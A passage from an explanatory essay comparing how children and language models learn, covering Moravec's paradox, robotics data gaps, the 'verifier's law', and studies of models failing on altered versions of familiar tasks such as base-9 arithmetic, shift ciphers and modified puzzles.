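Every model did worse on innovation than on imitation. Random choice among three objects would score about 33%, so text-davinci-003, at 8.9%, wasn't just guessing. It consistently passed over the useful object, and usually seems to have chosen the one that people mention alongside the missing tool.

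GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children on innovation. The standard errors were 4.3 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for the children, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.3, and a gap of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-4 and the adults, nearly 20 points, is much too large for that. The study is therefore good evidence that most of these models were poor at the task, but weak evidence that GPT-4, the best of them, was worse than a small child.

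The group's other experiment was harder. It used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when you put certain blocks, or certain combinations of blocks, on it. Four-year-olds who were free to play with a virtual version worked out which blocks mattered. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models and asked them about the machine, but the models failed to find the principle behind it. So did two reinforcement learning programs that had practised on every version of the rule. Those programs did learn from the results of their actions, which suggests that Sutton's approach isn't enough by itself to match a four-year-old.

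All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier, before reinforcement learning on checkable problems became a major part of training. Their scores can't show what a model of 2026 would do, and the improvement from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 is a reason not to assume the gap has lasted. Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had gained from its training on images or from human feedback. Repeating the same questions wouldn't settle much, because the teapot question has been published and newer models may have trained on it. Some of the models tested even named the group's earlier blicket articles as the source of their answers. A better retest would use new objects and a new machine, and would let the model decide which blocks to try, as the children did in 2023 while the language models only received the results.

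### Is there an order to reverse?

Text leaves out some of the ways people pass on culture. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, point out that children learn language through interaction and several senses at once, and from far less language than a model needs. According to Yiu and colleagues, children also tend to copy what an adult meant to do and leave out slips and failed attempts, although they sometimes copy pointless steps. A model in pretraining has no teacher whose intentions it can follow. Fine-tuning adds something like a teacher's corrections, but only after the model has trained on most of its text.

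This objection refutes the claim that models begin as Gregorian creatures, because a Gregorian creature uses other people's ideas for its own purposes and can ask what they meant. It does not refute the inversion thesis, which is about the products of culture and not the skills people use to pass them on.

Patel raised a second difficulty when he told Sutton that pretraining is already a very short form of reinforcement learning, because training corrects each guess the model makes against the text. If so, something like trial and error is there from the first step, and the order is not reversed.

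For each token, pretraining pushes a language model in the same direction, on average, as a simple form of reinforcement learning. Pretraining adjusts the parameters in the direction that increases log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the author's actual token. Suppose instead that the model picks a token according to its own probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the author's token and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning increases the log-probability of the chosen token in proportion to the reward. A match happens with probability *p*, so the average adjustment is *p* times the pretraining one.

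Pretraining is much faster than learning from reward. With 50,000 possible tokens, a model that knows nothing and learns only from reward needs about 50,000 guesses to get one right. In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer every time. With either method, the guess affects only the score, because the author's next sentence is already written. The model gets corrections from the start, before its guesses have any consequences.

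The most serious objection is that animals never climbed the tower in a strict order. Godfrey-Smith's evidence of imitation in a tortoise and a stingray suggests this, and human infants will repeat an action they have seen produce an effect. For this reason, Patel and Sutton disagreed about whether children begin by imitating. Patel thought they do, for instance by trying to make the sounds their mothers make. Sutton pointed to the first six months, when babies wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to show them how. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but considered copying a small addition to trial and error and prediction.

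Both could be right about different parts of childhood, since a baby can imitate one thing while discovering another by accident. If children learn in several ways at once, a model's training is more like a childhood in which each kind of learning happens separately, starting with reading, than a childhood in reverse.

The thesis doesn't require a strict order, only that no animal acquired a large body of culture before it could learn from what happened to it. A child who reads that stoves are hot has already felt warmth, cold and pain for years. A pretrained model has been trained on thousands of descriptions of burns, but nothing has ever happened to it because of what it did. In that sense it gets its knowledge in reverse order, with culture before experience, even though its learning method, predicting what comes next and correcting the error, belongs near the bottom of the tower.

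## Why do machines often master hard tasks before easy ones?

A pretrained language model learns from human writing before it has any experience of its own, so it can explain how to fold a towel although it has never touched one. Engineers who want a robot to fold a towel may have to steer its arms through the motions many times. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of mismatch long before such models existed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers now use "Moravec's paradox" to mean that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse.

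### Old skills and new ones

By 1965, computers could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their machines. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the results were a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained when he wrote. His university, Carnegie Mellon, had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable.

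Moravec explained this by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain evolved to do those jobs. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and our brains do it badly. We overlook how good we are at seeing and walking because nearly everybody can do both, and how badly we reason because until recently we had nothing to compare our reasoning with. On this view, how hard a task feels depends on how well our brains suit it, and is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

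Arithmetic is the clearest example. William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand and reached 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. He based the last figure on the retina, comparing its nerve cells with programs that detect edges and motion. He calculated that a machine would need a billion computations a second to match the retina and about ten trillion to match the whole brain.

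In his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec turned this into a forecast. He imagined a "landscape of human competence" that water slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had reached the foothills, and he expected machines to master the old skills on the peaks last, within another half century.

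He also thought engineers should build robots from the bottom up. In the 1991 paper, he expected robots with fixed programs to come first, in about 2000 to 2010. If one banged its elbow on a kitchen cabinet while cooking, it would keep banging it. The next generation would have "pain" and "pleasure" signals and would gradually switch to its other arm. The one after that would first rehearse the recipe in a simulated kitchen. Engineers would add human-like reasoning last, in the 2030s. This order is close to that of Dennett's tower, which runs from Darwinian to Skinnerian to Popperian creatures.

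In a 1998 exchange with Robin Hanson, available online from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec said the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in hoping to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". Pretraining a language model on text comes close to doing that, since people mostly write down what they can put into words. But he also said that the unconscious part needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge, and language models have had plenty of both. Their success is therefore stronger evidence against his advice about what to build first than against his estimate of the resources needed.

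### Is it the data?

The roboticist Ken Goldberg has a less biological explanation, which is that nobody has recorded enough examples of physical work. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Training a robot requires video paired with the commands that moved its motors, and the largest reported dataset of this kind held about one year of data. Much of it comes from human trainers who operate robots by remote control and choose every motion.

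Goldberg remarked that at that rate, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This shows the size of the gap but isn't a sensible forecast, because companies are collecting data faster. If the total doubled every year, one year's worth of data would grow to more than 100,000 years' worth in 17 years. Nobody knows whether a robot needs that much, particularly if its software starts from a model already trained on text and images.

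Engineers have looked for shortcuts, such as letting robots practise in simulators. Flying, walking and even backflips learned this way carry over to real machines. Simulated practice is much less reliable for handling objects, because a grip depends on friction, slight changes in the shape of materials, and exactly which surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Online video is another possible source of training data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including many clips of people cooking and folding laundry, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat pictures.

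Goldberg proposes putting specialised robots to work and saving the data they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. He therefore has a commercial interest in this remedy, but the data shortage is real whether or not his remedy is the best one. The shortage remained in January 2026, when *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discussed why robotics had not had a "ChatGPT moment".

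### Is it the checking?

A machine can also learn from practice, through reinforcement learning, but only if something can score its attempts. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which says that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei listed five conditions that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
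- Anyone can check a solution within seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- It can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

A sudoku meets most of these conditions. "Eat only bison and broccoli" does not, because the diet is easy to propose but testing whether it benefits people in general would take years. Karpathy made a similar point in a post that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. He thought the best predictor of what AI can learn is whether it can practise in an environment that it can restart, that allows a great many attempts, and that rewards the good ones. This would explain why models can do some hard tasks well and fail at easier ones. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, repeats Karpathy's example of models that excel at code and mathematics but wrongly suggest walking to a car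 wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there to be washed, but no standard exercise rewards a model for noticing that.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular, so the sample contains few tasks that could have counted against the law.

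### Or does the pattern come from us?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the same complaint in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading a script that nobody has deciphered. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, and focus instead on tasks like football, which is easy for people but hard for robots, or searching the web, which is easy for machines but hard for people.

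Suppose 400 tasks were divided equally among four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, hard only for people, and hard only for machines. A task's difficulty for people would then be unrelated to its difficulty for machines, because half the tasks that are hard for people would be hard for machines, and so would half the easy ones. If you left out the first two groups as uninteresting, every remaining task would be hard for one side and easy for the other. The paradox would look like a law of nature, but it would result from your choice of tasks.

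Nobody knows the real proportions, so this shows only that selection could produce the whole pattern. Even if there is no general rule, individual gaps still need explaining, such as why a computer could beat almost everyone at chess before a robot could reliably set out the pieces.

The explanations are compatible with one another, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Which tasks stay hard for machines | What it alone predicts |
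|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age | Those that our ancestors have done for longest | Old skills come last even where data and quick checks are plentiful |
| Missing data | Those that nobody has recorded in a usable form | A skill of any age follows soon after somebody records enough of it |
| Slow checking | Those where nobody can grade many attempts quickly | Of two equally well-recorded skills, the one that is easier to check comes first |
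| Selective attention | No particular kind | In a random sample of tasks, the ones people find hard are no easier for machines |

### The order in which abilities arrived

Walking and grasping are a good test of the evolutionary explanation, on which older skills should be harder for machines. Land animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before any primate grasped an object, so walking should be harder for robots than handling objects. Goldberg reports the reverse and explains that simulators produce usable practice for walking but not for handling objects. A defender of Moravec might reply that the human brain devotes a lot of tissue to the hands, even though they evolved recently. That may be right, but then the difficulty depends on the amount of brain tissue rather than the age of the skill.

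Vision is also an old skill, and Moravec's followers used to cite it as a typical hard problem for computers, until programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects in about 2012 and 2013. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but needed graphics processors to make them work. This partly supports Moravec, who always said that vision needed faster computers. The timing fits his landscape less well, because machines learned to recognise objects about a decade before they could do research mathematics, which should be on lower ground. Moravec also put social interaction on a peak, yet chatbots could converse fluently when they were still poor at proofs. Typed conversation is only part of social life, but it is the part that people have recorded in enormous quantities.

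AI models then improved quickly at research mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a test by the research institute Epoch AI. Its problems are research-level, with answers a program can check, and few people could solve any of them. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to the news site QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The later figure is based on a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50, but that can't explain much of the rise.

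In March 2026, the same kind of model did very badly at something ordinary people can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.50%. This was an unusually clear example of Moravec's paradox, and it lasted about six months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same day, it scored 99.9% on a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The difference suggests that some of the remaining gap came from the model's record-keeping.

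Ease of checking is a better explanation than evolutionary age or missing data for how quickly models mastered the games, because a game can restart at once and shows whether the player has won. If evolutionary age determined difficulty, the games should have taken much longer to master than the mathematics, since bees and crabs can also learn from the results of their own actions. If missing data did, a newly invented game should have been hard, since it has no large stock of recorded play. Ease of checking is still a guess, though. Developers may have trained models on similar games, or practice on code and mathematics may have made the models better at exploring in general.

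Computer use is also hard for the evolutionary account to explain. It is a recent skill that most people learn easily, so it should not be especially difficult for machines. But the early web agents that Karpathy worked on made no progress without first learning from text.

Robots that work with physical objects have progressed more slowly and in narrower settings. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, more than 15 years after the company's first tests on public roads, but in 2025 they still called on remote human operators when something unfamiliar happened. Ambi's sorting machines ran without supervision but dropped a package a few times an hour. Goldberg's figures of 100 million packages in 22 robot-years work out to about 500 an hour, so the machines dropped fewer than one package in a hundred. In his view, there were still no general-purpose robots in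 homes or factories in 2025.

### What children find easy

Children learn their first language without lessons. If the paradox applied within language, machines would be late to learn the grammar that children learn early.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, found an exception: most of the language models they tested learned three kinds of sentence in the same order as children. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from different random starting values, and tested each copy after every 100 steps of training. Each test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They compared the models with recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged between 18 months and nearly six years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions such as "What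 sound does a cow make?", and then sentences with a clause inside, such as "The boy that I saw sang". Of the 48 models, 46 followed the same order, compared with about eight expected if the order had been random.

The comparison is limited because the children had to produce each kind of sentence in ordinary speech at home, while the models only had to make verbs agree with their subjects. The models also learned in parallel, improving on 95% of the tests within the first 300 steps, though at different speeds. Nobody can test toddlers often enough to find out whether they also learn in parallel.

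The models also sometimes got the right answer for the wrong reason. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get it right. The same model will get "The cat of the ladies is hungry" wrong. On sentences like the second, the models never rose above chance for the hardest of the three structures. A larger version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained on about 220 times as much text scored above 75% on them. Like the digger wasp, the small models followed a cue that usually gives the right answer, and more text was enough to reduce that reliance.

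Evanson and colleagues suggest that children and models both learn simple sentences before complicated ones because simple sentences are more common and take fewer steps to put together. Either reason would make simple sentences easier for almost any learner, so the shared order is weak evidence that children and models learn in the same way. It is better evidence about the paradox, because it shows that what is easy for people can be easy for machines when both learn from broadly similar material.

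Children and language models learn from very different amounts of language. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, has asked entrants to train models on roughly as much language as a child might meet. Its two main tracks allow fewer than 100 million or 10 million words. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Commercial models typically train on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times the larger limit.

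Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and found that models trained on a child-sized amount of text generally don't reach human level on grammar tests. The comparison also favors the models in some ways. Most go through their text three to ten times, so 100 million words can amount to a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears a remark once. The text also isn't very childlike, since only about 10% of the winning entry's training words in the second competition came from speech to children.

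The comparison with children is also unfair to the models in other ways, because text leaves out the pointing and play that go with a parent's words. Making the training text more like what children hear hasn't helped much so far. Research cited in *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of training texts in many languages, found that speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar learning in English, French or German. Bazin and colleagues add that sorting texts from simple to complex, roughly as a child would encounter them, brought no consistent gain. So the children's advantage probably doesn't come from the words alone. It may come from gestures and shared attention, an inborn gift for language, or a better general method of learning, but these experiments can't yet separate those explanations.

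### The gaps that are left

Evolution plausibly explains part of why a child needs so little data to learn, since a child starts with inherited skills that an untrained network lacks. Where enough data exists, it can make up for this. Language, for example, quickly stopped being hard for machines once developers could supply trillions of words.

Moravec observed that our oldest skills are mostly unconscious. Nobody can say exactly how hard to squeeze a wet glass, so nobody has written it down, and a system that learns from text won't find it there. Because old skills are likely to be missing from the written record, evolutionary age and missing data predict that language models will struggle with many of the same tasks. The predictions differ when somebody finds another way to record or practise an old skill, as researchers did with labelled photographs for vision and simulators for walking.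 Both skills then became much easier for machines, although their evolutionary age had not changed. Missing data is therefore the better explanation of the gaps that remain, the largest of which is handling objects.

Learning to fold a towel is hard for a robot because practice is slow. A camera can tell whether the towel is folded, but if each attempt takes three minutes, including shaking the towel out again, one robot can make 480 attempts a day and would need nearly six years to make a million. A program that writes code can get through a million tests in far less time. Simulation would remove the delay, but simulated cloth and fingers aren't accurate enough yet.

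Evidence from robotics could still prove Moravec right. If companies collected thousands of years of varied data on handling objects and robots remained clumsy, a lack of data would no longer be a good explanation. The cause would have to be something about the age of the skill or the quality of robot hands. Ambi's 22 years of data can't settle the matter because they cover a narrow range of tasks.

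The paradox has not been a good forecasting rule. It was wrong about vision, and someone who relied on it in March 2026 would have expected the ARC games to stay out of reach for years. Narayanan worries that believing robotics is hard can persuade governments that they have decades to prepare. He is also cautious about his own doubts about AI reasoning, and says that a breakthrough could prove him wrong tomorrow. We can better predict when a machine will do a task by asking whether anyone has recorded it in a form the machine can use, and how many times a day the machine can try it, than by asking how hard it is for people.

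## Do language models break down when a familiar task is altered?

A language model trained on millions of worked sums may have learned a method that works on any sum, or something narrower that works only on sums like those in its training text. The biologists who moved the digger wasp's cricket had a similar question about her, and the three-step test applies to a model with little change.

A model's niche is the range of tasks and wordings common in its training, and the goal of its behaviour is a correct answer. That answer should change if a problem introduces a new rule of arithmetic, but not if it only adds a passing remark.

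Most experiments of this kind tested models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced. The scores are out of date, but the designs are still useful.

### New rules for old tasks

In base 10, 35 + 47 is 82. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, you carry when a column reaches nine. 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 83. Someone who understands why we carry can work this out with a little care. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and told it to think step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9.

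GPT-4 might have missed the instruction about the base. To check, the team asked it a much easier question that also depended on the new rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. They did the same for other tasks, and the table gives GPT-4's scores on five of them.

| Task | What changed | Items | Score, usual version | Score, changed version | Score on the easy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
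| Add two numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 1,000 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program will print | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 113 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 400 | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | East and west swap | 100 | 98.0% | 23.0% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 81 | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

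In the chess task, GPT-4 could always say where the swapped pieces started, but it judged moves from those positions only slightly better than chance (50%). The drop in the logic task was much smaller, and on most tasks the models still did better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can reason and recite at once, in different proportions for different tasks.

GPT-4 scored 74.0% on arithmetic in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, but programmers use bases 8 and 16, so those probably appear in far more text. A base's frequency in text predicted accuracy better than its closeness to 10.

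McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found an even sharper contrast with ciphers. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png" with a shift of 13 and "ecv" with a shift of 2. The reader decodes it by counting back. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and the team estimated that it is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2.

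In one test, GPT-4 was asked to decode ordinary sentences written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It was given 100 sentences for each of the 25 possible shifts, along with the shift used and an example. It decoded at least half of the sentences for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones, and fewer than 3% for any other shift. Spelling wasn't the obstacle, since it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. We would expect a person who could decode one shift to manage the rest.

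GPT-4's mistakes were often good English. One message, in a shift of 12, said that something was not exactly planned from the beginning. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." McCoy and colleagues explained such errors with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the code, and the second is how common such a sentence is in ordinary text. For a reader who has mastered the cipher, only one answer fits, so it doesn't matter how common the sentence is. For a reader who only partly understands it, several answers fit to some degree. If the right answer fits ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common, the wrong one comes out ten times more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training to predict text pushes a model towards the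 same results, not that the model does this calculation.

If this is right, a model should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely sentence, even if the cipher stays the same. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answers were likely sentences and 13% when they were jumbles of words. Asking models to decode step by step helps a good deal but leaves them far from perfect (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*).

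### A remark about small kiwis

Other researchers made changes that should not affect how a problem is solved. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from a popular set of school arithmetic questions into templates and filled in each one with 50 combinations of names and numbers. They tested 25 models on these 5,000 problems. Of these models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, as we would expect if some of the original questions had been in the training text. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the stronger models.

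The team then added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the score of every model the team tested, by more than 65% in the worst case, a small model called Phi-3-mini. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did significantly worse. Some models still did poorly after being shown eight solved versions of the same problem, although this helped others that were worse at the ordinary problems.

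Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The kiwi problem supports the narrower conclusion that the models followed a cue. Textbook problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so "use every number" is a good rule for them, as "check the burrow" is for a wasp. Some pupils probably follow it too. The team expected a child who understood the arithmetic not to waver in this way, but they had no children's scores to compare.

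### Puzzles without the catch

In a famous puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage, so he has to bring the goat back once. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) includes a version, based on earlier work by Williams and Huckle, in which the boat has three secure compartments, so the farmer can take everything across in one trip.

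The same set includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens a different door that hides no prize, and the contestant doubles her chance of winning by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, the host offers to let her switch without opening any door. Each door still has a one-in-three chance, so she gains nothing by switching. Somebody who only remembers the famous answers will bring the goat back in the river-crossing puzzle and tell the contestant to switch in this one.

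These puzzles are informative because the change makes them easier. Difficulty could explain why GPT-4 does worse in base 9 than in base 10, but not why it fails a river crossing with no constraints, which is easier than one with several.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles, each with a different answer from the original, and tested 11 models on them. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dated from October 2024 to May 2025. The best models solved almost all the original puzzles, but the models did significantly worse than people on the altered ones. They often confidently gave the famous solution even though it no longer fitted. Prompts that made them reason in a more structured way helped but didn't close the gap.

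If a model gave an unexpected but valid answer, the researchers rewrote the puzzle to remove the ambiguity. The main limitation is that all 149 versions come from only 25 puzzles, so the result may not apply to less famous problems, for which a model has no stock answer.

### Defining a concept and then misusing it

A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether this also holds for language models.

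"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it on everything. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong *f*. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake settlements known as Potemkin villages.

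"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% when editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example (the published rate is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

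In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and later graded their own answers. One question was about two people, where the father's grandfather of one and the mother's grandfather of the other were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when it graded it later.

The study has no human scores. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. This is plausible for rhymes but less certain for other concepts. People can also define concepts they can't use, like a pupil who recites the rule for dividing fractions but can't apply it. To address this, the team also required several correct uses of a concept before crediting a model with understanding it, but later answers were only modestly better under this stricter requirement. Some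 of the correct answers also depended on judgement, since behavioural scientists had to decide which psychological biases appeared in posts from a Reddit forum.

### Who deceived whom?

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people on very simple questions. One question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The answer is yes. The words are common and the grammar is simple, but the reader has to keep track of who did what to whom.

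They put 40 such questions to seven models in December 2023 and February 2024. Each model got every question three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to answer in one word, for a total of 1,680 answers. They also tested 400 people, who gave 24,000 answers. As a group, the models did no better than chance, though the best, ChatGPT-4, got 83% right.

The figures in the statistical analysis imply that a typical person would answer a typical question correctly about 96% of the time when the answer could be any length, and a typical model about 44% of the time. When the instruction was to answer in one word, people stayed at about 95%, while the models rose to about 69%. This halved the gap, which suggests that some of the models' trouble came from long answers that contradicted themselves, but a large gap of about 26 percentage points remained.

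Dentella and colleagues also pointed out that 51 people got everything right and no model did. This is a weaker argument, because it compares the best of seven models with the best of 400 people, 349 of whom made at least one mistake.

### What reasoning models did on the same tests

McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

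The gap between common and rare versions of a task came back on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. It also wrote much longer reasoning for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones, even when it was equally accurate on both. A person might also add correctly in base 9 but take longer than in base 10.

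The potemkin tests included DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on V3. The table converts Mancoridis and colleagues' scaled rates back into ordinary percentages.

| What went wrong | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged whether something was an example | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Failed to produce a valid example | 38% | 39% |
| Failed to edit an example correctly | 36% | 52% |
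| Contradicted itself about its own example | 6.5% | 2% |
| Disagreed with itself when grading its own answers | 19% | 25% |

R1 contradicted itself about its own examples less often than V3 did, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so only about 1.5% of the time. But R1 was clearly worse than V3 at editing examples, and the differences between them in judging and producing examples were small enough to be due to chance. So in early 2025, reasoning training had made models more consistent but not reliably better at applying concepts.

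Models improved a great deal after that. Their rapid progress on the ARC games counts against the view that a language model can do only what its training text already contained. However, altered puzzles test whether a model will wrongly repeat a memorised answer, and new games can't test this because no one has memorised an answer to them. A model could therefore be good at new games and still fail an altered river-crossing puzzle by bringing the goat back.

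As with the teapot question, running the published tests again wouldn't settle this, so researchers would need to alter the tasks in new ways.

### Are the tests fair?

People also go wrong on altered tasks. Dentella and colleagues gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 an old riddle that asks where to bury the survivors of a plane that crashes on a border. Both models failed to notice that survivors aren't buried, but the riddle is popular only because people miss this too. Dentella and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, can get such questions right when they think again.

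Of the tests described here, only the puzzles and the simple comprehension questions come with human scores, and people did better than the models on both. We don't know how people would do on the other tests. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would manage unfamiliar rules if they had enough time, but might do worse with a strict time limit. Most adults asked to add in base 9 for the first time would surely make some mistakes, though few would do as badly as Claude, which got fewer than 1% of the sums right.

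Some test questions were also faulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models failed a puzzle in which pairs of characters cross a river. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that many of these puzzles had no solution. The boat held three passengers, which makes the puzzle solvable only for up to five pairs, but the original study included puzzles with more than five and counted the results as failures of reasoning.

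Dentella and colleagues admit that one of their questions can be read in two ways. Steve hugs Molly and Molly kisses Donna, so the text doesn't say that anyone kissed Molly. But someone who thinks of a kiss as mutual could reasonably answer that Donna did. Such faults weaken a result only if they are common enough to explain it. A faulty question can't explain the models' errors on the kiwi problem, because anyone can check the right answer.

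One objection is that a wrong answer may show a limit of performance instead of a missing ability. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky use "competence" to mean an underlying ability (not Dennett's sense of the word) and "performance" to mean what someone does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the language.

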